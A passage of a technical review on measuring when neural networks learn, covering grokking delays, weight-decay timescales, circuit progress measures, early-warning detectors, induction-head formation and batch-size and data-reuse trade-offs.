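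Leaving out the 59 censored runs probably makes some exponents too shallow, since the slowest runs are missing. Kataria also fitted an accelerated failure time model to all 356 completed runs. It ordered 71% of comparable pairs of runs correctly, compared with 50% by chance, and its coefficients had the same signs as the exponents above. The matching signs don't show how much the sizes of the exponents would change if the censored runs were included.

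The formula and the S5 curves differ sharply when data is scarce. When the training set shrinks from 27.5% to 26.5% of the table, the formula predicts only about 8% more updates, since (27.5/26.5)^2.04 ≈ 1.08. Power and colleagues measured an increase of 40–50%, which would require an exponent of roughly −9 to −11. The two results don't contradict each other, because the task and architecture are different and Kataria tested nothing below 30%. But the formula doesn't describe this steep region, and anyone who used it there to decide how many updates to run could stop training far too early.

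Golwala's single runs show a similar bend. Crossing time falls by a factor of four between 20% and 30% of the table and doesn't clearly change between 40% and 50%. One power law can't fit both parts of such a curve.

### Why an update count needs its settings

The size of an update depends on the training settings, so "10,000 updates" means little without the learning rate, batch size, optimiser and weight decay. The learning rate η and weight decay λ together give a rough timescale for the gap between fitting the training data and generalising. Weight decay alone shrinks the squared parameter norm V by a fraction of about 2ηλ per update, though gradients from the training data partly counteract this.

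Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, assume that test accuracy crosses when V has fallen from its value at the training crossing, V_mem, to a lower level V*. This gives

gap ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

where κ compares the actual rate of shrinkage with that of decay alone. They measured κ at about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer and between 0.18 and 0.37 for three other architectures. After setting the constants from one configuration, they predicted the gap in 26 other runs with an average error of 18%, although the gaps varied 41-fold. With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and κ = 0.24, V takes about 2,900 updates to fall to a quarter of its value. With η = 0.0001 it takes 29,000.

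Other studies find similar scaling. In the one-layer transformers of *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), the gap was proportional to weight decay to the power −1.02. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that generalisation time is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). Kataria's exponents of −0.50 and −0.64 are much shallower. One likely reason is that Kataria excluded censored runs, which were more common at weak weight decay. Kataria's times also include memorisation, because they start at the first update.

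The effect of these settings depends on the optimiser. Unlike AdamW, Adam with "coupled" L2 regularisation adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales the two together, so the same λ can have different effects in the two optimisers. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, predicts different gaps for the two methods. Kim also shows that, in a simplified model with weak decay, the time is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where β is the momentum, the fraction of each step carried over into the next.

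The number of updates needed can depend even on a setting that papers often leave at its default, such as ε in AdamW. AdamW divides each step by a running measure of gradient size plus ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero. In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) varied ε from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹ and found that networks on tasks of intermediate size generalised fastest at around 10⁻⁴. Batch size affects how noisy each update is and how much computation it takes.

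### What a cap of 150,000 updates can show

In Kataria's experiment, nearly all runs with weight decay of at least 1 generalised, compared with fewer than 60% of those with weight decay of 0.1. Kataria concludes that weaker decay suppresses generalisation "regardless of training duration". The experiment can't show this because runs were capped at 150,000 updates, so a run that would generalise at update 200,000 looks the same as one that never would. The accelerated failure time model can't settle the question either, because under its Weibull distribution every run eventually generalises.

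The cap was also much tighter for some configurations than for others. The product ηλ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.09, so the same number of updates gave some networks 900 times as much weight decay as others. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, crossing time multiplied by ηλ averaged 9.58. At Kataria's weakest combination, that average would put the crossing near update 96,000, and scarce data could easily push it past the cap. Other settings with weak decay generalised well before the cap. Kataria ran one configuration with weight decay of 0.1 in five separate trials, and it generalised every time, after about 13,000 updates on average.

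Networks trained for longer have generalised with weak weight decay or none. Power and colleagues' division run, which had no weight decay, would have counted as a failure if training had been capped at 150,000 updates. Acharya and Dhakal trained a two-hidden-layer network on addition mod 41 with weight decay of 0.1 and found a delay of about 200,000 updates.

Controlling the parameter norm also suggests that some networks that appear unable to generalise only need more updates. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the parameters after every update to hold their norm at a chosen level. The networks generalised at each level between 0.85 and 1.15 times the norm at which they would normally have done so, but raising the norm by a tenth of that value roughly doubled the time they took. A network held at a high norm would therefore appear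 unable to generalise if training stopped after a fixed number of updates. In the first-passage experiments, Truong and colleagues had frozen the norm or removed weight decay after memorisation, and none of six networks generalised, but those networks may also have needed more updates.

There may still be a true threshold for weight decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a study of two-layer networks, argues that weight decay has to exceed a threshold before the trigonometric structure used for modular addition can form. An experimenter could test for one by extending the weak-decay runs to several longer caps. If the share of successful runs kept rising, the shorter cap would have caused at least some of the failures. If crossing times grew without limit as weight decay fell towards some value above zero, that would be evidence for a threshold.

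### Predicting the size at which grokking begins

Song and Ye used crossing times to study why small networks often generalise without a gap while larger ones grok. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the division table modulo each of ten primes from 97 to 139. For each network size, they measured how long the network took to reach 99% validation accuracy on division, and how long an identical network took to reach 99% training accuracy on the same number of random examples. Random examples have no rule to learn, so the time taken to fit them measures memorisation alone.

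Memorisation time and generalisation time both fell as the networks grew, but memorisation time fell faster, so small networks generalised before they could memorise and large ones memorised first. Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, which means about 55,000 parameters could hold the training set for p = 113. Enough capacity to memorise the training set wasn't sufficient for grokking, because some networks with more than enough still generalised without a gap.

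The smallest network that groks with all ten seeds was predicted to be the size at which the two curves meet. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the predictions were typically about 48% too high. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the generalisation time and the observed gap come from the same validation curves. The observed sizes also mark the first sign of a delay rather than a long plateau, because the gaps can be very short. At p = 97, the shortest gap for a network of width 56 was two epochs, or about 20 updates.

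Song and Ye then fitted formulas to the two times and extrapolated them. The formulas no longer meet beyond p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), so no network size should grok consistently on larger tables. In tests, consistent grokking became rarer. It still occurred in five cases between p = 173 and 191, but at none of the sampled sizes for p = 193, 197 or 199. Acharya and Dhakal's gap disappeared from p = 67 upwards with a different architecture and recipe, so the limit is not a fixed property of modular arithmetic. Song and Ye's predictions were also weaker when they varied weight decay. Across seven values and six primes, they could determine both sizes in only 19 of 42 cases, and the predicted sizes agreed poorly with the observed ones.

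Their times are in epochs, and converting them to updates can reverse a comparison. With a batch size of 512, an epoch takes 10 updates at p = 97 and 19 at p = 139. Their fitted formula predicts that a network of a given size needs about 15% fewer epochs to generalise at p = 139 than at p = 97, but about 60% more updates.

### Updates and total computation

A wider network can generalise in fewer updates but need more computation overall. Kataria estimates that the computation per update grows with the square of the width. Doubling the width cuts the number of updates by 17% but, by this estimate, quadruples the computation per update, so total computation rises about 3.3-fold.

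Kataria suggests using about 58% of any additional computation to increase width, but this doesn't follow from the formula. If total computation rises with width, the narrowest network that still generalises needs the least computation.

Kataria's estimate of computation covers only one example's forward pass, the calculation of outputs from inputs. Computing the gradient multiplies this by a roughly constant factor, which doesn't affect a comparison of widths. The number of examples, n, matters when comparing datasets, because full-batch training processes all of them at every update. Doubling n cuts the number of updates by a factor of 4.1, but each update takes twice as much computation, so the total falls only by a factor of about two.

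In Song and Ye's experiment, wider networks need fewer epochs to generalise, with the number of epochs proportional to the number of parameters to the power −1.11. If the computation per epoch is proportional to the number of parameters, doubling the parameters reduces total computation by about 7%. Extra width saves computation only when the number of updates falls by a larger factor than the computation per update rises.

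A method's speedup in elapsed time can also differ from its speedup in epochs. Lopatin and colleagues sped up grokking by adding a second copy of the parameters that pushes the first along directions where the training loss hardly changes. On modular division, their method needed about 102 times fewer epochs than AdamW and took 88 times less time. On a handwritten-digit task, it needed about 106 times fewer epochs but took only 58.5 times less time.

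## Measuring when the generalising circuit forms

The generalising circuit can start to form thousands of updates before the test crossing time. Researchers date its formation with a progress measure, a quantity computed from the network's internals that tracks the circuit's growth during training.

### Why test accuracy jumps late

Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer has the largest logit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test input. Accuracy can still be zero if a wrong answer remains slightly more probable on each input.

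Test loss has no such cut-off, but it can also stay high while the generalising circuit grows, because the memorising circuit adds to the logits on unseen inputs too. Suppose that for one unseen pair mod 113, the generalising circuit adds 6 to the correct logit, the memorising circuit adds 10 to a wrong one, and all other logits are zero. The network answers wrongly with a loss of about 4.0, not far below the 4.7 of random guessing. The generalising circuit alone would answer correctly with a loss of about 0.25. If the memorising circuit's contribution shrinks from 10 to 4, the network's answer becomes correct, although the generalising circuit hasn't changed.

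### A circuit that adds by rotation

To separate the two contributions, Nanda and colleagues first worked out how their finished network adds modulo 113. The network places each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. It then computes the answer in three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
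2. The middle layers combine them into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)).

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113. For a = 100, b = 50 and c = 37, a + b − c is 113, which corresponds to k full turns of the circle.

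With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five key frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their cosines. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the other frequencies were slightly harmful by the end of training.

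### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these deletions into two progress measures, which they computed throughout training.

Restricted loss measures how well the network would do with only the key frequencies. For each candidate answer, the logits for all 12,769 input pairs form a 113 × 113 grid. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves in a and b. The experimenter keeps the constant term and the terms for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies, sets everything else to zero, and computes the loss from the resulting logits. A low restricted loss means the trigonometric circuit could do the task alone.

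Excluded loss measures how well the network fits its training set without the trigonometric circuit. The experimenter removes only the key frequencies and computes the loss on the training pairs. A memorising circuit should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should barely affect it. Excluded loss therefore stays low as long as the network can fit the training set by memorisation, and rises as the network comes to rely on the trigonometric circuit.

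In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases.

- **Memorisation, up to update 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss both fell, while restricted loss and test loss stayed high. The network was fitting its training set without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall. Training loss and test loss stayed flat, so neither would have revealed the change. The squared parameter norm fell smoothly, which Nanda and colleagues take as a sign that weight decay was driving the change.
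- **Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss dropped suddenly, and the parameter norm fell sharply as the network shed its memorising circuit.

### One run with several learning times

This one run gives at least four answers to the question of how long the network took to learn addition.

| Event | Update |
|---|---|
| Circuit starts to form | 1,400 |
| Formation phase ends | 9,400 |
| Test accuracy approaches 100% | about 10,000 |
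| Cleanup ends | 14,000 |

Which network appears to learn faster can depend on the event being measured. Suppose a second network's circuit starts to form at update 3,000 and its formation phase ends at update 7,000. It starts later than the first network but finishes earlier. A change to the training recipe that only speeds up cleanup would make test accuracy rise earlier without changing how quickly the circuit forms.

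Completion is also harder to date than the table suggests, because restricted loss kept falling during cleanup. The circuit was good enough to solve the task before update 9,400, but it was still improving. To get a reproducible date, an experimenter can fix a threshold for restricted loss in advance and record when the loss falls below it. The date will depend on the threshold, as it does for test accuracy.

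### Circuits made of parts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis from modular addition to other groups, including S5, the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects. They found that networks represent each element as a matrix, multiply the matrices for a and b, and multiply the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The trace of the final product (the sum of its diagonal entries) is largest when c is the correct answer. Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

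Each group has several suitable sets of matrices, called representations, and a network can use more than one. The main S5 network used two. It learned the "sign" representation, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, around epoch 250, and the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, around epoch 50,000.

So the date of formation can differ 200-fold depending on which part of the circuit the experimenter tracks. The sign representation only narrows the answer from 120 candidates to 60. Removing it from the finished network raised the loss to 0.0006, whereas removing the standard representation raised it to 7.23, well above the 4.79 of random guessing. For this network, the later date is a much better indicator of when it became able to do the task. In another run, the network learned different representations at different times, and test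 performance improved in two phases.

Restricted and excluded loss also worked on S5, where they showed three partly overlapping phases. But the choice and number of representations varied across 50 seeds, so the experimenter has to identify the key components afresh for each network. This normally means studying the finished circuit after training, then computing restricted loss on the saved checkpoints to see when the circuit appeared. A different circuit that formed early and later disappeared could go unnoticed, because the measure tracks only the components that survived.

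*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, finds that nearly all evidence for internal early-warning signals is retrospective in this way. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures can't predict when a network will generalise.

### Attributing the transition to layers and updates

Some newer methods don't require the experimenter to know the algorithm. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, split a network's final output into contributions from individual training examples, parameters and updates:

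final output = initial output + contributions of training examples + contributions of weight decay

Adding up the contributions for one layer shows when changes to that layer mattered most. Eichin and colleagues applied this to a transformer learning addition mod 113. Training accuracy was almost perfect by about update 800, and test accuracy reached 100% at update 1,939. Cyclic patterns in the contributions had appeared more than 1,400 updates earlier, around updates 450 to 500.

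The output layer had the most influence during memorisation. The middle layers then became more influential, and finally the embedding and output layers adjusted to them. Eichin and colleagues therefore describe the last phase as the outer layers aligning with a mechanism already present in the middle layers. This refines the idea that the network is mainly removing memorised answers in that phase.

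They tested this by copying the finished network's attention layer and first feed-forward layer into a new network with random parameters everywhere else. The new network generalised within 200 updates and skipped the memorisation phase. Layers copied from update 1,539 also led to rapid generalisation, though with slightly lower final accuracy. So at least 400 updates before test accuracy reached 100%, the middle layers already held most of what the network needed to generalise. Layers from earlier updates might also have worked, so update 1,539 is an upper bound on when this happened.

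The method needs a detailed record of training and a lot of computation. It approximates an integral along each update, and the reconstruction matched only 75% of the transformer's answers with 10 points per update, but all of them with 100. Eichin and colleagues caution that the contributions are not causal explanations, which is why the layer-copying experiments matter.

### Detecting the transition during training

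Golwala proposes a detector that can run while the network trains. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) uses the network's internal representations of held-out inputs, taken just before the output layer. It groups inputs by their correct answer and compares the distances between the groups' centres with the spread inside each group:

ILDR = mean squared distance between centres / mean squared distance from an input to its own centre

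The ratio rises when inputs with the same answer move together and inputs with different answers move apart. Golwala takes the ratio at update 3,000 as a baseline and raises a flag when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times that value. In all eight seeds of multiplication mod 97, the flag came before generalisation, by an average of 950 updates (standard deviation 250). The parameter norm was not useful as a warning because it dropped an average of 450 updates after generalisation. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) finds a similar lag in internal representations, so a value measured at the test crossing time may be far from its final value.

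The lead time varied a lot with the task and the amount of data. On S5, the flag came at update 5,400 and generalisation at 20,200, although this was a single run. An early flag on S5 might reflect a partial circuit such as the sign representation, which ILDR can't distinguish from the complete one. The lead disappeared when Golwala used more of the modular table for training:

| Share of table used for training | ILDR flag | Test accuracy above 95% | Lead in updates |
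|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12,400 | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| 30% | 3,300 | 3,800 | 500 |
| 40% | 3,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |

Golwala concludes that with plenty of data, the representations reorganise at nearly the same time as the network generalises. But the detector could not have given much warning in the last two runs, because it takes its baseline at update 3,000 and these networks generalised at updates 3,000 and 3,100. An earlier baseline would be needed to tell whether the reorganisation still comes well before generalisation.

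The flag also doesn't show how soon generalisation will follow. Golwala tried stopping training 200 updates after the flag, which saved 18.6% of the updates on average over five seeds. Validation accuracy at that point was 99.3% in one run, between 31% and 37% in three, and 7.1% in the fifth. So the saving mostly came from stopping before the network had learned the task.

In another experiment, Golwala changed the training settings once the flag appeared. Raising the learning rate fivefold brought generalisation forward from about update 5,600 to 4,900, on average over three seeds. When the learning rate was cut to a tenth, two of the three networks didn't generalise within 20,000 updates. Golwala sees this as suggestive evidence that ILDR tracks a condition for generalisation. However, the experiment didn't make the same changes at other times, so it can't show that their effect depends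 on making them when the flag appears.

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) saved a network's state at many points between memorisation and generalisation. From each point, they raised or lowered weight decay for a short period, returned it to its original value, and measured how far the test crossing time moved. In one run, a network learning to tell whether two numbers had the same parity fitted the training set at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,625.

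Before about epoch 5,000, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent relation to the shift in crossing time. Starting around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger weight decay reliably brought generalisation forward and weaker decay delayed it. Later changes were also less likely to lead the network to a different solution, as judged by whether the loss stayed low on a straight line between the parameters of the changed and unchanged networks.

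On the same task, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. The response to weight decay changed more than 4,000 epochs before generalisation in the example run, so the two methods evidently detect different events. Lin and Wang's method shows when weight decay starts to control the pace of training, but doesn't identify the circuit responsible. It also takes a lot of computation, as they trained 3,310 altered copies of the network for that one run.

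A detector must also avoid false alarms on networks that won't generalise. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) therefore reports false-alarm rates alongside lead times, and finds that the lead time depends on the threshold. Its test set has only five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, so even a detector that caught all five could have a true detection rate as low as 55%. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) guards against false alarms by requiring its measure to exceed both ten times the baseline and a fixed minimum. The fixed minimum prevents alarms that would occur only because the baseline was close to zero.

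### Induction heads

Researchers often measure when a circuit forms in a language model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model has processed in training. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If "Ann Lee" appeared earlier in a text and "Ann" appears again, the head makes "Lee" more likely as the next word.

The usual form of the circuit needs two layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Lee" also records that "Ann" came before. When "Ann" appears again, the induction head finds that record and copies "Lee" to the output. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks this process into five computations, grouped into three subcircuits whose interaction produces the sudden change in loss. Barez and colleagues also note that in controlled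 settings, many heads develop gradually and only their combined effect looks sudden.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads formed between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement, but when the researchers changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier. It also appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise never showed it.

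That window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not fixed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models on a billion tokens with different batch sizes and context sizes (the number of tokens in each training sequence). To track the circuit, they gave each model a random sequence twice in a row and measured how strongly each head, during the repeat, attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. They then fitted straight-line segments to the curve of these measurements and took the first bend as the point when the circuit formed.

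With B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence, they found

updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

tokens ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. At a context size of 1,024, the formulas give the following dates:

| Batch size | Updates until formation | Tokens until formation |
|---|---|---|
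| 16 | about 2,800 | about 46 million |
| 512 | about 780 | about 407 million |

The larger batch is 3.6 times faster in updates but 8.9 times slower in tokens, so which recipe is more efficient depends on the measure. Another reason the token counts are approximate is that Aoyama and colleagues saved checkpoints only every 100 million tokens later in training.

When more of the training sequences contained repeated word pairs, induction heads became stronger but didn't form significantly earlier. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, they didn't form at all.

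These models were trained on each part of their text only once, so they had seen 46 million tokens of distinct text by then. A model trained several times on a smaller text might have formed the same circuit, so 46 million tokens can't be treated as the amount of data required. Nanda and colleagues' run used the same 3,830 examples throughout, so the times measured in it don't show how much data the circuit needed either.

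## Separating the effect of data from the effect of updates

Enlarging a training set usually also changes something else, such as the number of updates, the batch size or how often training repeats each example. To find out which change made a network generalise sooner, an experimenter can train networks on a grid of dataset sizes and update counts.

### The data-by-updates grid

Each row of the grid stands for a training-set size n and each column for a number of updates. With a constant learning rate, one run fills a whole row, because the experimenter can test the network each time it reaches one of the update counts. If the learning rate falls on a schedule that ends with the run, a network halfway through a long run differs from one at the end of a run half as long, so strictly each cell needs its own run.

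Reading along a row shows how long a network takes to generalise from a fixed training set. Reading down a column shows how much data it needs within a fixed number of updates. These readings can favour different networks, as the crossing times of two imaginary networks illustrate:

| n | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | update 40,000 | not by update 100,000 |
| 4,000 | update 12,000 | update 3,000 |
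| 8,000 | update 9,000 | update 2,000 |

With a budget of 100,000 updates, network A needs 2,000 examples to generalise and network B needs 4,000. But when both have 4,000 examples, B generalises in a quarter as many updates. With a budget of 10,000 updates, A needs 8,000 examples, more than B does. An experimenter who looked only at that column would conclude that B needs less data, without seeing that this is true only for short budgets.

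Even a full grid can't hold everything else fixed. At a constant batch size, a column mixes the effect of having more distinct examples with that of repeating each one less. With full batches, every network in a column makes the same number of passes, but the computation per update grows with n. Running a column both ways helps, because a difference that appears in both can't come only from the number of passes or only from small-batch noise.

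### Why a single pass can't separate them

In one-pass training, the number of distinct examples n equals batch size × updates, so at a fixed batch size all runs lie on one diagonal of the grid. With a batch size of 100, a network that generalises after 5,000 updates has seen 500,000 distinct examples. We can't tell from this run whether it needed all 500,000 or could have managed with 50,000 used ten times each.

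Doubling the batch size lets the experimenter double the number of training examples without changing the number of updates, but each update then averages over twice as many examples and is less noisy. An improvement could come from the extra examples or from the less noisy updates. Separating the two requires some account of how batch size affects the number of updates training needs.

### The batch-size trade-off

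The standard account comes from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. A batch of B random examples gives the true gradient plus noise whose variance is proportional to 1/B. When batches are tiny, noise dominates, so doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per update. When batches are huge, any two of them give nearly the same gradient, and doubling the batch mostly wastes computation. If every update uses the best step size,

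progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B)

Here B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across individual examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Averaging over a whole run leads to

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S is the number of updates and E the number of examples processed to reach a given level of performance. S_min is the smallest possible number of updates, which training approaches with very large batches, and E_min is the smallest possible number of examples processed, which it approaches with very small ones. Since E = B × S, the same relation can be written more simply:

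S = S_min + E_min/B

E = E_min + B × S_min

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and processes twice the minimum number of examples. For a task with S_min = 1,000 and E_min = 100,000, the critical batch size is 100:

| Batch size | Updates | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 900 | about 1,111 | 1,000,000 |

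Going from a batch size of 100 to 900 saves 44% of the updates but processes five times as many examples.

Which of two networks needs fewer updates can also depend on the batch size. Suppose a second network has S_min = 500 and E_min = 200,000. At a batch size of 50, it needs 4,500 updates and the first network needs 3,000. At a batch size of 1,000, it needs 700 and the first needs 1,100. So comparing update counts at one batch size isn't enough to tell which network needs fewer updates at others.

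McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. Most runs fitted the formula well. Critical batch sizes ranged from about 20, for a network that reconstructs images of house numbers, to millions, for agents that play the video game Dota 2. The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during training, so a measured value applies only to the performance level at which it was taken.

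The formula doesn't give the number of distinct examples needed, because E counts an example again each time it is repeated. The derivation also covers only training loss, although McCandlish and colleagues found similar curves for test error on three small image datasets.

It applies even less to full-batch training on arithmetic tables. When batches are drawn without replacement from a fixed set of n examples, the variance of the batch noise is proportional to 1/B − 1/n, which is zero when the batch is the whole training set. Full-batch runs on addition mod 113 therefore have no batch noise. If such a network generalises in fewer updates with a larger n, the cause must be some effect of the data other than reduced batch noise.

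### Recent tests of the trade-off

Experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026 support the formula in some settings and contradict it in others. *Power Lines* (2025) reports good fits across several model sizes and target losses. For a model with 3.3 billion parameters, full measurements would have taken too much compute, so the study used the formula to estimate the critical batch size from two runs. With a batch size of 2,016, the model reached a loss of 2.1688 after 23 tokens per parameter. With 4,032, it reached nearly the same loss after 30. Doubling the batch took 30% more data but 35% fewer updates, which gives a critical batch size of about 4,610. Two runs are just enough to solve for the formula's two unknowns, so they can't test whether the formula holds for this model.

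*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly during training instead of inferring it from gradient noise. The researchers then started training with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a slightly lower loss than in its original training run, with 43% fewer updates.

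The formula implies that smaller batches always use less data to reach a given loss. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that this held only early in training, when the loss was still high. Larger batches needed less data to reach low losses. They fitted a different curve, in which each target loss has a minimum batch size that can reach it and a larger, optimal size that uses the least data. Both sizes rose as the target loss fell.

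All the runs behind these curves used the same constant learning rate, whereas McCandlish and colleagues assume the best rate for each batch size. A rate that suits large batches could make training on small ones too noisy to reach a low loss. But tuning the rate may not remove the problem. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also found a minimum batch size for each target loss, even with a well-tuned rate, in models that generate text by refining all of it over several steps.

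Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, accounts for this with a formula that adds separate terms for model size, batch size and number of updates:

loss = E₀ + a/(parameters)^α + b/(batch size)^β + c/(updates)^γ

More updates shrink only the last term, so a small batch limits how low the loss can go. For training runs with AdamW and tuned learning rates, the fitted formula puts the best batch size for D tokens of text at 0.667 × D^0.566. That works out to about 12,000 updates of 83,000 tokens each for 1 billion tokens, and about 89,000 updates of 1.1 million tokens each for 100 billion. Under McCandlish and colleagues' formula, the best batch size for a limited amount of data would always be one. Schaipp's fit also has a flaw, because it puts E₀ near zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly.

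Because of this disagreement, an experimenter can't count the updates needed at one batch size and use the 2018 formula to estimate the count at another. Running several batch sizes and tuning the learning rate for each is safer.

### Fresh data against reused data

To measure how much repeating data hurts learning, an experimenter can train the same network twice for the same number of updates, once on a small set used many times and once on new examples at every update. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) did this for image classifiers in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. They call training on reused data the "Real World" and training on fresh data the "Ideal World". Their main experiment used 50,000 images for 100 epochs in the Real World and 5 million images once in the Ideal World, with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule.

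No natural dataset of this type was large enough, so they generated 6 million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared networks by soft error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With the number of updates fixed, a hundredfold increase in distinct examples made surprisingly little difference. Networks trained on reused examples and those trained on fresh ones had similar soft errors across a wide range of architectures, and for 500 randomly generated architectures the two errors were often within three percentage points of each other.

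Architectures that needed fewer updates to learn from fresh images also tended to generalise better when trained on 50,000 reused images. For instance, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, did better in both conditions than a fully connected network that could represent all the same functions.

Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training both versions when training error on the reused images fell to 1%. Until then, networks with different n followed roughly the same curve, and afterwards the test performance of the version with reused images hardly changed. More data helped mainly by delaying this point, which kept updates useful for longer.

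Grokking doesn't follow this pattern, and the stopping rule would end a grokking experiment before the network generalised. Nakkiran and colleagues also found larger gaps between the two versions with small datasets and without data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They note that the gap can also be large when test error rises and falls during training. Their result supports using reused images as a good substitute for fresh ones up to the stopping point, but it doesn't carry over to a few thousand equations repeated for 10,000 epochs.

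### Three tasks on which repetition helped

On some mathematical tasks, networks trained on reused data do better than networks trained on fresh data for the same number of updates. Charton and Kempe found this in their multiplication experiments, where only networks trained on repeated data learned the task. They also trained networks to compute greatest common divisors (GCDs) of numbers up to a million, and scored them by how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 they predicted correctly. After about 1.05 billion examples, counting repeats, networks trained on 25 million distinct examples scored 62 on average, those trained on 100 million scored 37, and those trained on fresh data scored 27.

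These experiments formed a grid of dataset sizes and training lengths, and the best n depended on how long training lasted:

| Examples processed | Updates | Best n among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.5 million | 1 million or 5 million |
| 150–300 million | 2.3–4.7 million | 10 million |
| 450 million–1.05 billion | 7–16 million | 25 million |

Networks trained on small datasets improved faster at first, but then overfitted and stopped improving. The dataset an experimenter would recommend from the first row alone is at least five times smaller than the one they would recommend from the last row alone.

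Longer runs also changed the result for multiplication. With 100 million distinct examples, none of 30 networks learned it within 600 million examples processed. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 networks reached 99% accuracy, so the earlier failures came at least partly from too few updates. Networks trained on fresh data still failed after 2 billion examples, and it is unclear whether they would ever succeed.

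The third task was to find the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 10 × 10 matrices. Four of 30 networks trained on repeated data learned it, compared with none of five trained on fresh data. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because five networks with the same success rate of 4 in 30 would all fail about half the time.

Charton and Kempe also changed the pattern of repetition while holding n and the number of updates fixed. They picked 50,000 of the 100 million GCD examples at random and drew a quarter of all training examples from this set. Each of the 50,000 appeared about 3,000 times, and each of the others four or five times. The average score rose from 27 to 69. Hand-picking the repeated examples brought little or no further gain, but mixing repeated and other examples within each batch was essential. So n and the number of updates don't fully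 describe a training run, and an experimenter also has to report how evenly training repeats the examples.

### How a small sample can speed up learning

*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such savings. One of its main tasks is sparse parity, in which the input is a row of +1s and −1s and the answer is the product of the values at a few hidden positions. With 20 positions, six of which matter, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs. A two-layer network trained full-batch on 16,384 of them learned the task in 1,500 updates. The same kind of network trained on all the inputs needed more than 2,000 updates, each using 64 times as many examples, so it took at least 85 times as much computation.

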